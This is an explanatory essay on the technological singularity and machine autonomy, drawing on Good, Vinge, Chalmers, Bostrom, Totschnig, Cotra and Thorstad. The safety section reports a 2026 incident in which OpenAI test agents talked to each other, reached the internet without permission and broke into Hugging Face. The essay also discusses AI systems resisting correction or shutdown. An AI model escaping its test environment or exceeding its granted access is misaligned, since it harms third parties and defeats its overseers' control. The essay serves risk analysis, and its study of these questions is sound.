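# Could a rapid transition to highly autonomous machines amount to a singularity?

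## The singularity idea and the claim about autonomous machines

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence, advances so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite or undefined. People have applied it to history since the 1950s, and most have expected the trigger to be machines that take over the work of invention. In one version of the idea, machines work, do research and build more machines without people. Its supporters hold that a fast transition to such machines would compress years of technological progress into months or less, too quickly for anyone to steer. Critics doubt that the machines' gains would build on each other for long, and some doubt that the rest of the world would change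 as fast as the machines even if those gains continued.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of a fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gave the idea one sentence, in which he described no mechanism and did not mention thinking machines.

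The picture of history as a curve bending upwards is older still. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the singularity idea, traces this picture to the American writer Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed measuring progress by the coal that society burned. Adams later drew history as a line approaching the vertical, which he calculated it would reach by about 2025.

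The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

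The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that creating such intelligence would be a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He reasoned that animals adapt to new problems little faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials at far higher speeds would, he thought, leave people as far behind as people have left animals. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and he argued that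 without superhuman minds such progress would produce a glut of inventions but no singularity.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He extrapolated from trends in computing and other technologies to predict that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would merge with machines around 2045.

### Three things the word has meant

These writers used "singularity" in different senses. One is runaway growth, in which increases in a quantity make it grow ever faster. In its strict form this is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which a quantity in a model grows without bound. No physical quantity can do that, so the date indicates at most when the model will stop applying.

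Vinge used the word in another sense, to mean a limit to prediction. Eden and colleagues note that those who chose the word were thinking less of mathematics than of black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies beyond it. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of AI, explains the reasoning with chess: to know where the computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The example also shows that the limit is partial, because a spectator who cannot foresee any of the moves can still predict who will win.

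The word can also mean a break in human history after which people's lives, or their place in the world, are different in kind. Kurzweil wrote of a "rupture in the fabric of human history". Such a break need not be fast. The adoption of farming was one, and it took thousands of years.

People who combine these senses of "singularity" can contradict themselves. Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools (steady acceleration, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and found that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years, to 2099 assumes that progress will be both smooth and predictable. Vinge denied that anyone could predict it, and Good's argument gives reason to doubt that it would stay smooth, since machines that design chips would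 presumably improve them faster than human designers have. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on the field, the word has been used so inconsistently that AI alignment researchers have mostly stopped using it.

Eden and colleagues identified two features shared by the various accounts of the singularity, acceleration and discontinuity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) also includes the quantity that accelerates. He describes a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history.

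The general form of the singularity idea is useful because it can be applied to different quantities. Adams applied it to coal, and Kurzweil to the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Thorstad criticizes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this hypothesis is plainly false, but he distinguishes it from weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious and worth serious study. An objection to one version of the idea may therefore not apply to another. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, uses this point by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and arguing that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety.

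### The claim, premise by premise

A significantly autonomous machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that carries out long and varied work, including research or production, without people directing or correcting the steps. A singularity-like event is a machine-driven change that compresses years of technological progress into months or less, so that people cannot foresee or steer it in time. The definition asks for no infinite quantity and no machine that towers over every human mind. The claim is that a rapid transition to significantly autonomous machines would be an event of this kind, and it rests on five premises:

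1. Machines can do the work without people.
2. That work includes making better machines, or more of them.
3. The gains feed back strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further gains.
4. Each round of the process is quick.
5. Society can neither slow the process nor absorb its results in time.

The second premise covers two loops. In one, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on the software part of this loop, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The other loop is physical. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, and that these robots then dig the minerals,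 drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots.

The claim needs both the third and fourth premises, which are easy to confuse. If the feedback is strong but each round takes ten years, the world changes enormously, but people have decades to respond. The process stalls if each round yields less than the last, even if rounds take only a week. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop a software-driven explosion. Diminishing returns and shortages of computing power or data count mainly against the third premise, tasks that resist automation count against the first, and long training runs count against the fourth.

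The fifth premise concerns whether people could stop the process. Vinge thought they could not, even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chan and colleagues are less fatalistic. They ask governments to find out how far the companies have automated their research, and to develop ways of steering or constraining an explosion before one starts, which would be pointless if the premise were certain.

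The claim requires all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 33% chance. That is much too low to predict the event, but far from negligible for an event of this size.

Disputes over the third premise often involve two kinds of growth, exponential and hyperbolic. Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Something that doubles every two years is twice its original size after two years, four times after four, and about a thousand times after twenty. The increases get much larger, but the doubling time stays the same. Thorstad points out that even exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion, and most writers have faster growth in mind, especially hyperbolic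 growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Exponential progress in AI is therefore not by itself a sign that an explosion has begun. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and say that an explosion would be a change in kind.

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Thorstad's example is a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are near the surface and bite within minutes, while the last are deep and wary and can each take days or weeks to catch. Many social scientists believe that researchers likewise find the easy ideas first. Adding machines to the research workforce is like adding anglers to the pond, where the daily catch rises only if the number of anglers grows faster than the fish become hard to catch. Economists measure this balance with a number called the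 returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when it is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

### Why speed matters for safety

A slow transition would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, see three dangers in an abrupt one. First, change could outrun society's ability to adapt. AI might speed up the design of a virus and its vaccine equally, but the virus then spreads on its own, while people must manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Second, people could lose oversight of the machines. As they drop out of AI research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to spot faults, and a system with bad aims could corrupt the successors it helps to build. Chan and colleagues point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on separate security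 tests. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Third, checks on power could erode. Rival states, companies and branches of government restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest, and an abrupt transition could turn one state's modest military lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues call all these effects uncertain and add that AI could also speed up safety research.

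### What company leaders say

Several people who run AI companies now say that the singularity is near or has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then do the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been saying so since January, and he repeated it on November 22, 2026, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI. *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (El Cronista, 2026) also includes a reply from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said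 that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Google's developer conference in May 2026 that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he explained that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word and talks about "the AI exponential" instead.

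All of these people have money at stake, because their companies sell AI and the belief that AI is about to remake the world helps them raise capital and hire. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes investors organising around the same belief, including those who have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up pursuing AI that improves itself. This financial interest is a reason to discount the announcements, but it does not make them false or explain everything these companies' people say. For example, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the Chan paper, which asks governments to consider compulsory reporting by companies like their own.

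That paper also states that the gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Clark put his name to it in September and announced the singularity in October. The two statements are consistent only because he uses "singularity" to mean scientific progress that people struggle to keep up with, which can begin well before any explosion. Altman uses the word even more loosely. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that people will adapt, which in effect drops the fifth premise.

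Some experts outside the companies set a stricter test. Academics quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) responded to Altman by saying that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that even the Hugging Face break-in did not amount to a singularity. The agents had escaped their test environment, which Jackson counts as one part of a singularity, but they were still pursuing a task people had given them, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI could shut them down.

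## What makes a machine significantly autonomous

The first premise of the singularity claim is that machines can do the work without people. Engineers, philosophers and forecasters understand "without people" differently, because they use the word "autonomous" for at least four abilities:

- Working unattended: the machine carries out its task without people guiding it.
- Choosing its own goals: the machine decides for itself what it is ultimately working towards.
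- Resisting direction: the machine can refuse instructions, or escape people's attempts to correct or stop it.
- Self-sufficiency: the machine, or a population of machines, can maintain and reproduce itself without human labour.

### How the four abilities come apart

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can work unattended. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) contrasts assembly-line robots, which are reliable because people have carefully prepared their surroundings, with a self-driving car, which must find the right action on an unprepared street. People have fixed the purpose of both machines. The European Union's AI Act describes autonomy similarly, as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" (quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, 2025).

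*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, who can be another AI. By this definition, an agent that consults a second AI at every step has little autonomy, even though the two together may need no people. The singularity claim is about independence from people, so assessing it requires examining the whole group of machines.

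Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean choosing one's own goals. Kant called this the capacity to "give oneself the law", and Totschnig calls it full autonomy. An agent would have it if it decided by itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

When people talk about losing control of AI, they fear that it will resist direction. An AI can resist direction without choosing its own goals, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

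In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to use robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories. A machine could direct everything and still fail this test. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work as instructed. He thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

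In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Bächle objects that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, because nothing is fully self-sufficient or self-directed. Even people depend on their bodies, language and laws. The objection is sound, but it barely weakens the singularity claim, which concerns only independence from human labour.

### Could a machine choose its own goals?

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have held that a rational machine would never change its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. Their reasoning, which Totschnig calls the finality argument, is that a rational agent judges every possible action by its final goal. Abandoning that goal would make achieving it less likely, so the agent will always judge that a mistake. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make paper clips grows vastly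 more capable, keeps its goal and converts the universe into paper clips.

Totschnig replies that the finality argument wrongly separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world. For one thing, that understanding determines what the goal means. Once the AI has used up all the paper and all the people, it would have to decide whether clip-shaped objects that nobody can ever use still count as paper clips. That depends on difficult questions about meaning, and nobody can predict how a superhuman machine would settle them. More technical wording would not remove the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may prove wrong. Totschnig compares the machine to someone today whose instructions mention phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning.

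Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would consider whether its goal is worth pursuing. It would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it. It would therefore examine the goal people gave it and adopt the goal only if it seemed valid. He concludes that people can be sure such a machine would not pursue just any goal they gave it.

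The argument about meaning shows that careful wording cannot fully determine what a machine will do, but not quite that the machine chooses its goal. An executor who interprets an unclear will may surprise the family, but is still trying to carry out the dead person's wishes. Totschnig says that reinterpretation amounts to full autonomy for all practical purposes, which is fair if the worry is about surprises.

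The argument about validity is more ambitious but weaker. It assumes that a machine which understands why goals need justification will also care whether its own goal has one. An anthropologist can understand why a community observes a taboo without feeling bound by it, and a machine might understand human values in the same way. Totschnig could answer that anyone so detached has not really understood what a goal is, but that makes the motivation part of the definition of "understand". In 2020 he could say that existing machines knew only narrow domains, such as road traffic, and so could not test his view. Current language models can discuss the sources of value at length, yet they mostly go on doing what their users ask, which is weak evidence against it.

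The finality argument also rests on a doubtful assumption, that the machine has a single well-defined goal to protect. Developers do not write such a goal into a language model. Its aims come from training and may be neither consistent nor stable. Totschnig therefore seems right that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous machine, but too certain about how such a machine would behave. Segerdahl (2022), a research ethicist who discussed the paper, questions the habit he sees throughout this debate of looking for the right human self-image to project onto future AI.

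### Would an autonomous machine have to be ethical?

Totschnig ends up worried about which law a machine would give itself. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, also start from Kant but find the idea of autonomy reassuring. Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it. A mosquito's bite is not autonomous, because only chemistry and biology explain it.
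2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Hooker and Kim defend with a test. An agent's reasons must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Lying merely for convenience fails the test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop working. The test permits the lie that office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police, that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. If everyone lied for that reason, the police might believe nobody, but they still would not learn the hiding place. Nothing in the test refers to human beings, so Hooker and Kim hold that it binds machines too.

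Hooker and Kim's conclusion that truly autonomous machines are ethical depends on a strict sense of "explain". In the ordinary sense, a swindler's reasons explain his lies, because he wants the money and counts on most other people being honest. But if Hooker and Kim are right, he cannot justify his lies by reasons that he would accept from everybody. The strict sense requires such a justification, so by that standard he is not acting autonomously at all. Their conclusion therefore works much like a definition of "truly autonomous", and gives people no assurance that the machines they actually meet will be ethical.

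Hooker and Kim partly concede this. They distinguish true autonomy from independence of human control, and they warn that independent machines can ignore any code of ethics programmed into them. In an earlier version of the paper, which he wrote alone, Hooker (2018) admits that some of the machines would be "clever scoundrels". The argument works better as advice to designers, who could build machines that give reasons for what they do and then check those reasons. In the 2018 version, Hooker also distinguishes autonomy from self-chosen goals and from resistance. He thinks designers could preset a machine's goals without compromising its autonomy, since nature and society do the same to people. He also thinks a fully autonomous household robot would consent to being switched off for repairs.

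### Autonomy is not intelligence

*Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) describes intelligence, in common usage, as involving reasoning and the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in unfamiliar situations. A thermostat has none of these abilities, yet it works unattended for years. But it does only one thing, which is react when the temperature crosses a set value. A superhuman chess program is far more intelligent, and a human partner adds nothing to its play. But it too does only one thing, so its independence doesn't change the rest of technology.

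A model that proves theorems when asked may be more intelligent than a thermostat, in the ordinary sense, but less autonomous. A person poses the problem, waits for the proof and decides what to do next. Feng and colleagues note that a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, whereas a weak agent can run freely on a simple task. They regard autonomy as a design decision. The model's dependence on people may therefore be weak evidence of its limits, since somebody could write a program that keeps supplying it with problems.

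A team of agents that runs a research project for weeks, choosing experiments, noticing failures and changing its approach, is significantly autonomous. This is true even if a person set the overall aim and can stop the work at any time, and even if people run the power station that supplies the electricity. Each agent may be no more intelligent than the theorem-proving model, but the team adds persistence, which includes recovering from mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

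A machine that runs without supervision is not significantly autonomous if it still needs correcting. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes how an Uber test car, driving itself in Arizona with a safety driver on board, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had left it without automatic emergency braking because they feared false alarms.

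The last case is a factory in which robots assemble robots day and night, using motors that people make elsewhere. Whether the factory counts as autonomous depends on which process is being considered. Assembly is highly autonomous, but the multiplication of robots is not, because the factory can build only as many as the supply of motors allows.

### What the singularity claim needs

The relevant processes are two loops, one in which machines help make better machines and one in which they help make more machines. For the singularity claim to hold, the pace of machines' work in one of these loops must not depend on human labour, but the machines need not have most of the traits people associate with autonomy.

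Significantly autonomous machines do not need to choose their own final goal, because a company that wants better AI can supply it. They would constantly have to choose subordinate goals, such as which hypothesis to test next, but Totschnig distinguishes these from the final goal. Machines could even pick their own research questions, as the best scientists do, while still working towards a better AI system because people told them to.

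Bruiger would not accept this separation. He argues that a truly autonomous system maintains and reproduces itself as an organism does, and therefore has its own values. In his view, its builders face an unavoidable trade-off between autonomy and control. He also doubts that a mere tool could have all the capabilities people want from general AI. Organisms have their own values because natural selection eliminated those that did not value survival. But a machine could repair itself because its assigned job requires it, much as a crew maintains a ship for its owner. If Bruiger is right, machines able to drive the loop would be harder to control and probably harder to build.

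Significant autonomy does not require consciousness either. Wheeler thinks that the most demanding kind of autonomy involves forming and revising one's own plan of life, and he leaves open whether that requires consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the autonomy of AI agents as the capacity to act without external direction, and do not require human-like mental states. The loop depends only on results, so a better chip design is just as useful if the machine that produced it is not conscious.

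Machines can accelerate research while obeying every instruction, but their ability to resist direction matters to the fifth premise, that society could not slow the process. Society would find it harder to do so if machines could escape control. Rivalry between companies or states could also prevent a slowdown, as Vinge argued, even if every machine stopped when told to.

The singularity claim does not require machines to be completely self-sufficient. In the software loop, machines can improve algorithms on chips that people made, so they need to be independent only of human research labour. The physical loop requires much more independence, since it includes mining, manufacturing and repair. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty, largely because robots lack the dexterity and durability of human bodies.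 Lee's doubts would count against any early date for a singularity if it required self-sufficiency, but they count much less against a loop that runs inside data centres.

### Degrees, domains and a threshold

Engineers have long graded automation by level instead of treating it as all or nothing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work. Wheeler, building on the philosopher Margaret Boden, grades autonomy by how far a system's behaviour comes from its own experience, how far it arises from the system's organization instead of an outside design, and how far the system can examine and change that behaviour. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales that rate the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng and colleagues rate the user's role, from an operator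 who directs the work to an observer who only watches.

Such scales describe how an agent works but not whether a field of work still needs people. A laboratory could give every agent the highest rating and still rely on its staff to decide which results matter. In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a better measure for this purpose, which is how far output would fall if the people were removed. Farm output would fall by 100% because the tractors would sit idle. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

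Cotra uses this measure to define three milestones:

| Milestone | What happens in a given sector |
| --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce some output, however little |
| Parity | Removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase output |

Machines may reach these milestones at different times in different sectors, so they could pass parity in AI research while still being unable to do the work of a mine. Deployment matters as well as ability. If people still maintain the power stations, the AI population may not be self-sufficient, even if AI systems could have learned to do that work.

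Autonomy is a continuous scale, but a line at "significantly autonomous" marks a real threshold if crossing it changes what limits the loop. Below that line, extra machines help only until they have to wait for people, while above it the pace depends on the machines, their computing power and the physical world. Adequacy is too low a bar, because machines working at a hundredth of the usual speed would not transform anything. Parity may also be too low, since people could still do a few tasks that hold up everything else. Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research is more suitable: the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. She admits that the number is arbitrary, but a loss that small would show that human labour no longer sets the pace.

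The machines would also have to keep this up when something unexpected happens. Cotra guesses that today's AI agents would get stuck within weeks if left to run AI research alone. Lee raises a similar problem for chip factories, where thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. Cotra answers that future systems could be trained on that knowledge or work it out by trial and error.

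Even a real threshold could be hard to see. The way to test whether machines could take over research would be to hand it over to them, but nobody would do that while they were only just adequate. Cotra expects self-sufficiency to be ambiguous for a period, because people will still do odd jobs throughout the industry and it will be unclear whether anything would stop without them.

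## The argument that machines would design ever better machines

The expectation of an intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, rests on the argument that better machines would be better at making machines, so each advance would help to produce the next. The argument is needed because machines that took over AI research from people might make a few quick improvements and then struggle as people had. It is the main theoretical support for the third premise of the singularity claim, that the gains feed back strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further gains.

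### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that an "explosion" would follow once people had a machine good enough to put to work designing a better one. He gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. An ultraintelligent machine would outdo people at all intellectual work, including designing machines. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each of its successors.

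Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition.

The argument's weak point is the word "better", which does not specify how much better. If the first machine improves on its human designers by 10%, its successor improves on it by 5%, and each later gain is half the last, every machine is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21% better than the designers. If every gain is 10%, the machines are a hundred times as capable as the designers after 49 rounds. Gains that shrink more slowly, from 10% to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5%, do add up without limit, but a hundredfold improvement would take more than ten billion billion rounds. Good's conclusion therefore needs the unstated premise that each improvement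 makes possible another of at least similar size.

### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. His version has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
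3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He expects the first step within centuries and takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. His conclusion could therefore be true without anything like a singularity, since improvement spread over decades would leave people time to respond.

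Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might still lack understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The machine-learning systems built since then are stronger evidence for the premise than either argument.

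Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Some methods of producing intelligence can't be improved to produce more of it. Chalmers gives the example of biological reproduction, since getting better at sex would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may be another, because a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. To reject the premise, one would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that people's ability to build intelligence runs out at exactly their own level. Either is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence.

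The amplification premise depends on an assumption missing from Good's argument, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each machine can exceed its creator by at least the ratio by which that creator exceeded its own, and enough repetitions would produce superintelligence. The thesis has to hold only for some type of machine that people can build, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence.

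In support of the thesis, he observes that fairly small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. The computing pioneer Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

Chalmers also admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. For example, successive 10% gains become shrinking percentage gains if one measures the logarithm instead. He also offers a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Whether the second ability rises depends on which ability it is, and he finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This version suits the software loop because a system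 that improves AI code need not be good at anything else.

### Faster thinking and deliberate restraint

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computer chips, and that the designers are programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite.

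No machine in this scenario is more intelligent than the first. An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other, and he thinks a large increase in speed could make up for a disappointing increase in intelligence. The laws of physics rule out infinite speed, and the arithmetic also leaves out bottlenecks, such as the time a factory needs to make each new chip.

Chalmers qualifies all three of his premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He defines the term narrowly because the conclusion would be trivially true if defeaters included everything that could prevent a singularity. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others involve motives. People might lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, and AI+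 systems might decline to build successors, perhaps because they see that successors would not serve their interests.

He thought motives were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, but was not sure they would prevent it permanently. When he discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block AI+, because a foreign power might then get it first. Vinge made the same argument about rivalry.

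### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaces the chain of machines with a rate:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system a given amount more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the equation relating the two as true by definition. The equation can't be used to make a forecast until someone supplies values for both terms.

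Bostrom used the equation to ask how long machines would take to go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, long enough to try out policies and train new experts. A moderate one would last months or years, so existing institutions could respond but nobody could build new ones in time. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, and the outcome would depend entirely on preparations already in place. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

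He expected optimization power to rise in two stages. First, a promising project would attract more money and researchers. Then the system would pass what he called the crossover, the point after which it would contribute more to its own improvement than people do. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around human level. Enough computers might already exist to run vast numbers of copies, a machine that read quickly could absorb whole libraries within weeks, and one missing insight might be all that held a system back.

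Bostrom's best-known illustration starts with a system whose capability doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, which implies that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. At the crossover, the system contributes as much as the people do, so the total effort has doubled, and it keeps rising with the system's capability. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capability becomes infinite at 18 months. In a pure hyperbola with the same end date, that doubling would take nine months. It is shorter here because Bostrom kept the constant human effort in the sum, which makes the early growth quicker.

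The assumption about recalcitrance does most of the work. If one changes only that, and keeps the same pace at the crossover, the example comes out like this:

| Recalcitrance as capability rises | First doubling after the crossover | Thousandfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
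| Rises in proportion | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doublings differ by a factor of two, but the eventual outcomes differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The starting pace also matters. If capability had been doubling every day before the crossover instead of every 18 months, the thousandfold increase would take one day, nine days or four years. Bostrom was therefore justified in saying that rising recalcitrance would not by itself rule out a rapid takeoff, since it does not do so if the early rounds are already very quick.

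*Superintelligence 6* lists assumptions that Bostrom's argument needs but his chapter does not state. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Another is that fast progress before the crossover will either be explosive in itself or bring the crossover close. The guide gives the example of Google. If its search engine became 10% quicker to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Many organizations have such feedback without being transformed by it, because their products supply so little of what they need to make the next product. AI that writes code and runs experiments supplies much more of it, which is a reason to treat AI differently, but how much more has to be established by evidence because it cannot be derived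 from the equation.

The guide also casts some doubt on whether attention and money would speed up progress. Government funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but the usual indicators of progress in those technologies hardly responded, and some stayed close to a straight line. The guide describes this as a quick look at one field.

A commenter in the same discussion doubted that a human-level AI would have any libraries left to read, because its makers would already have used every source of improvement they could get to reach that level. Events have supported the objection. Developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human level at most things, and spent heavily on computing power throughout. This largely used up two sources of sudden, easy gains, so Bostrom's argument now depends mostly on the feedback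 after the crossover.

### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before one looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. He counts among them the claim that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until machines exceed people as people exceed mice. He adds four more reasons for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, growth runs into physical limits, and machines' performance has risen much more slowly than their computing power. He says that none of these makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but that together they mean its defenders need to give strong reasons for expecting one.

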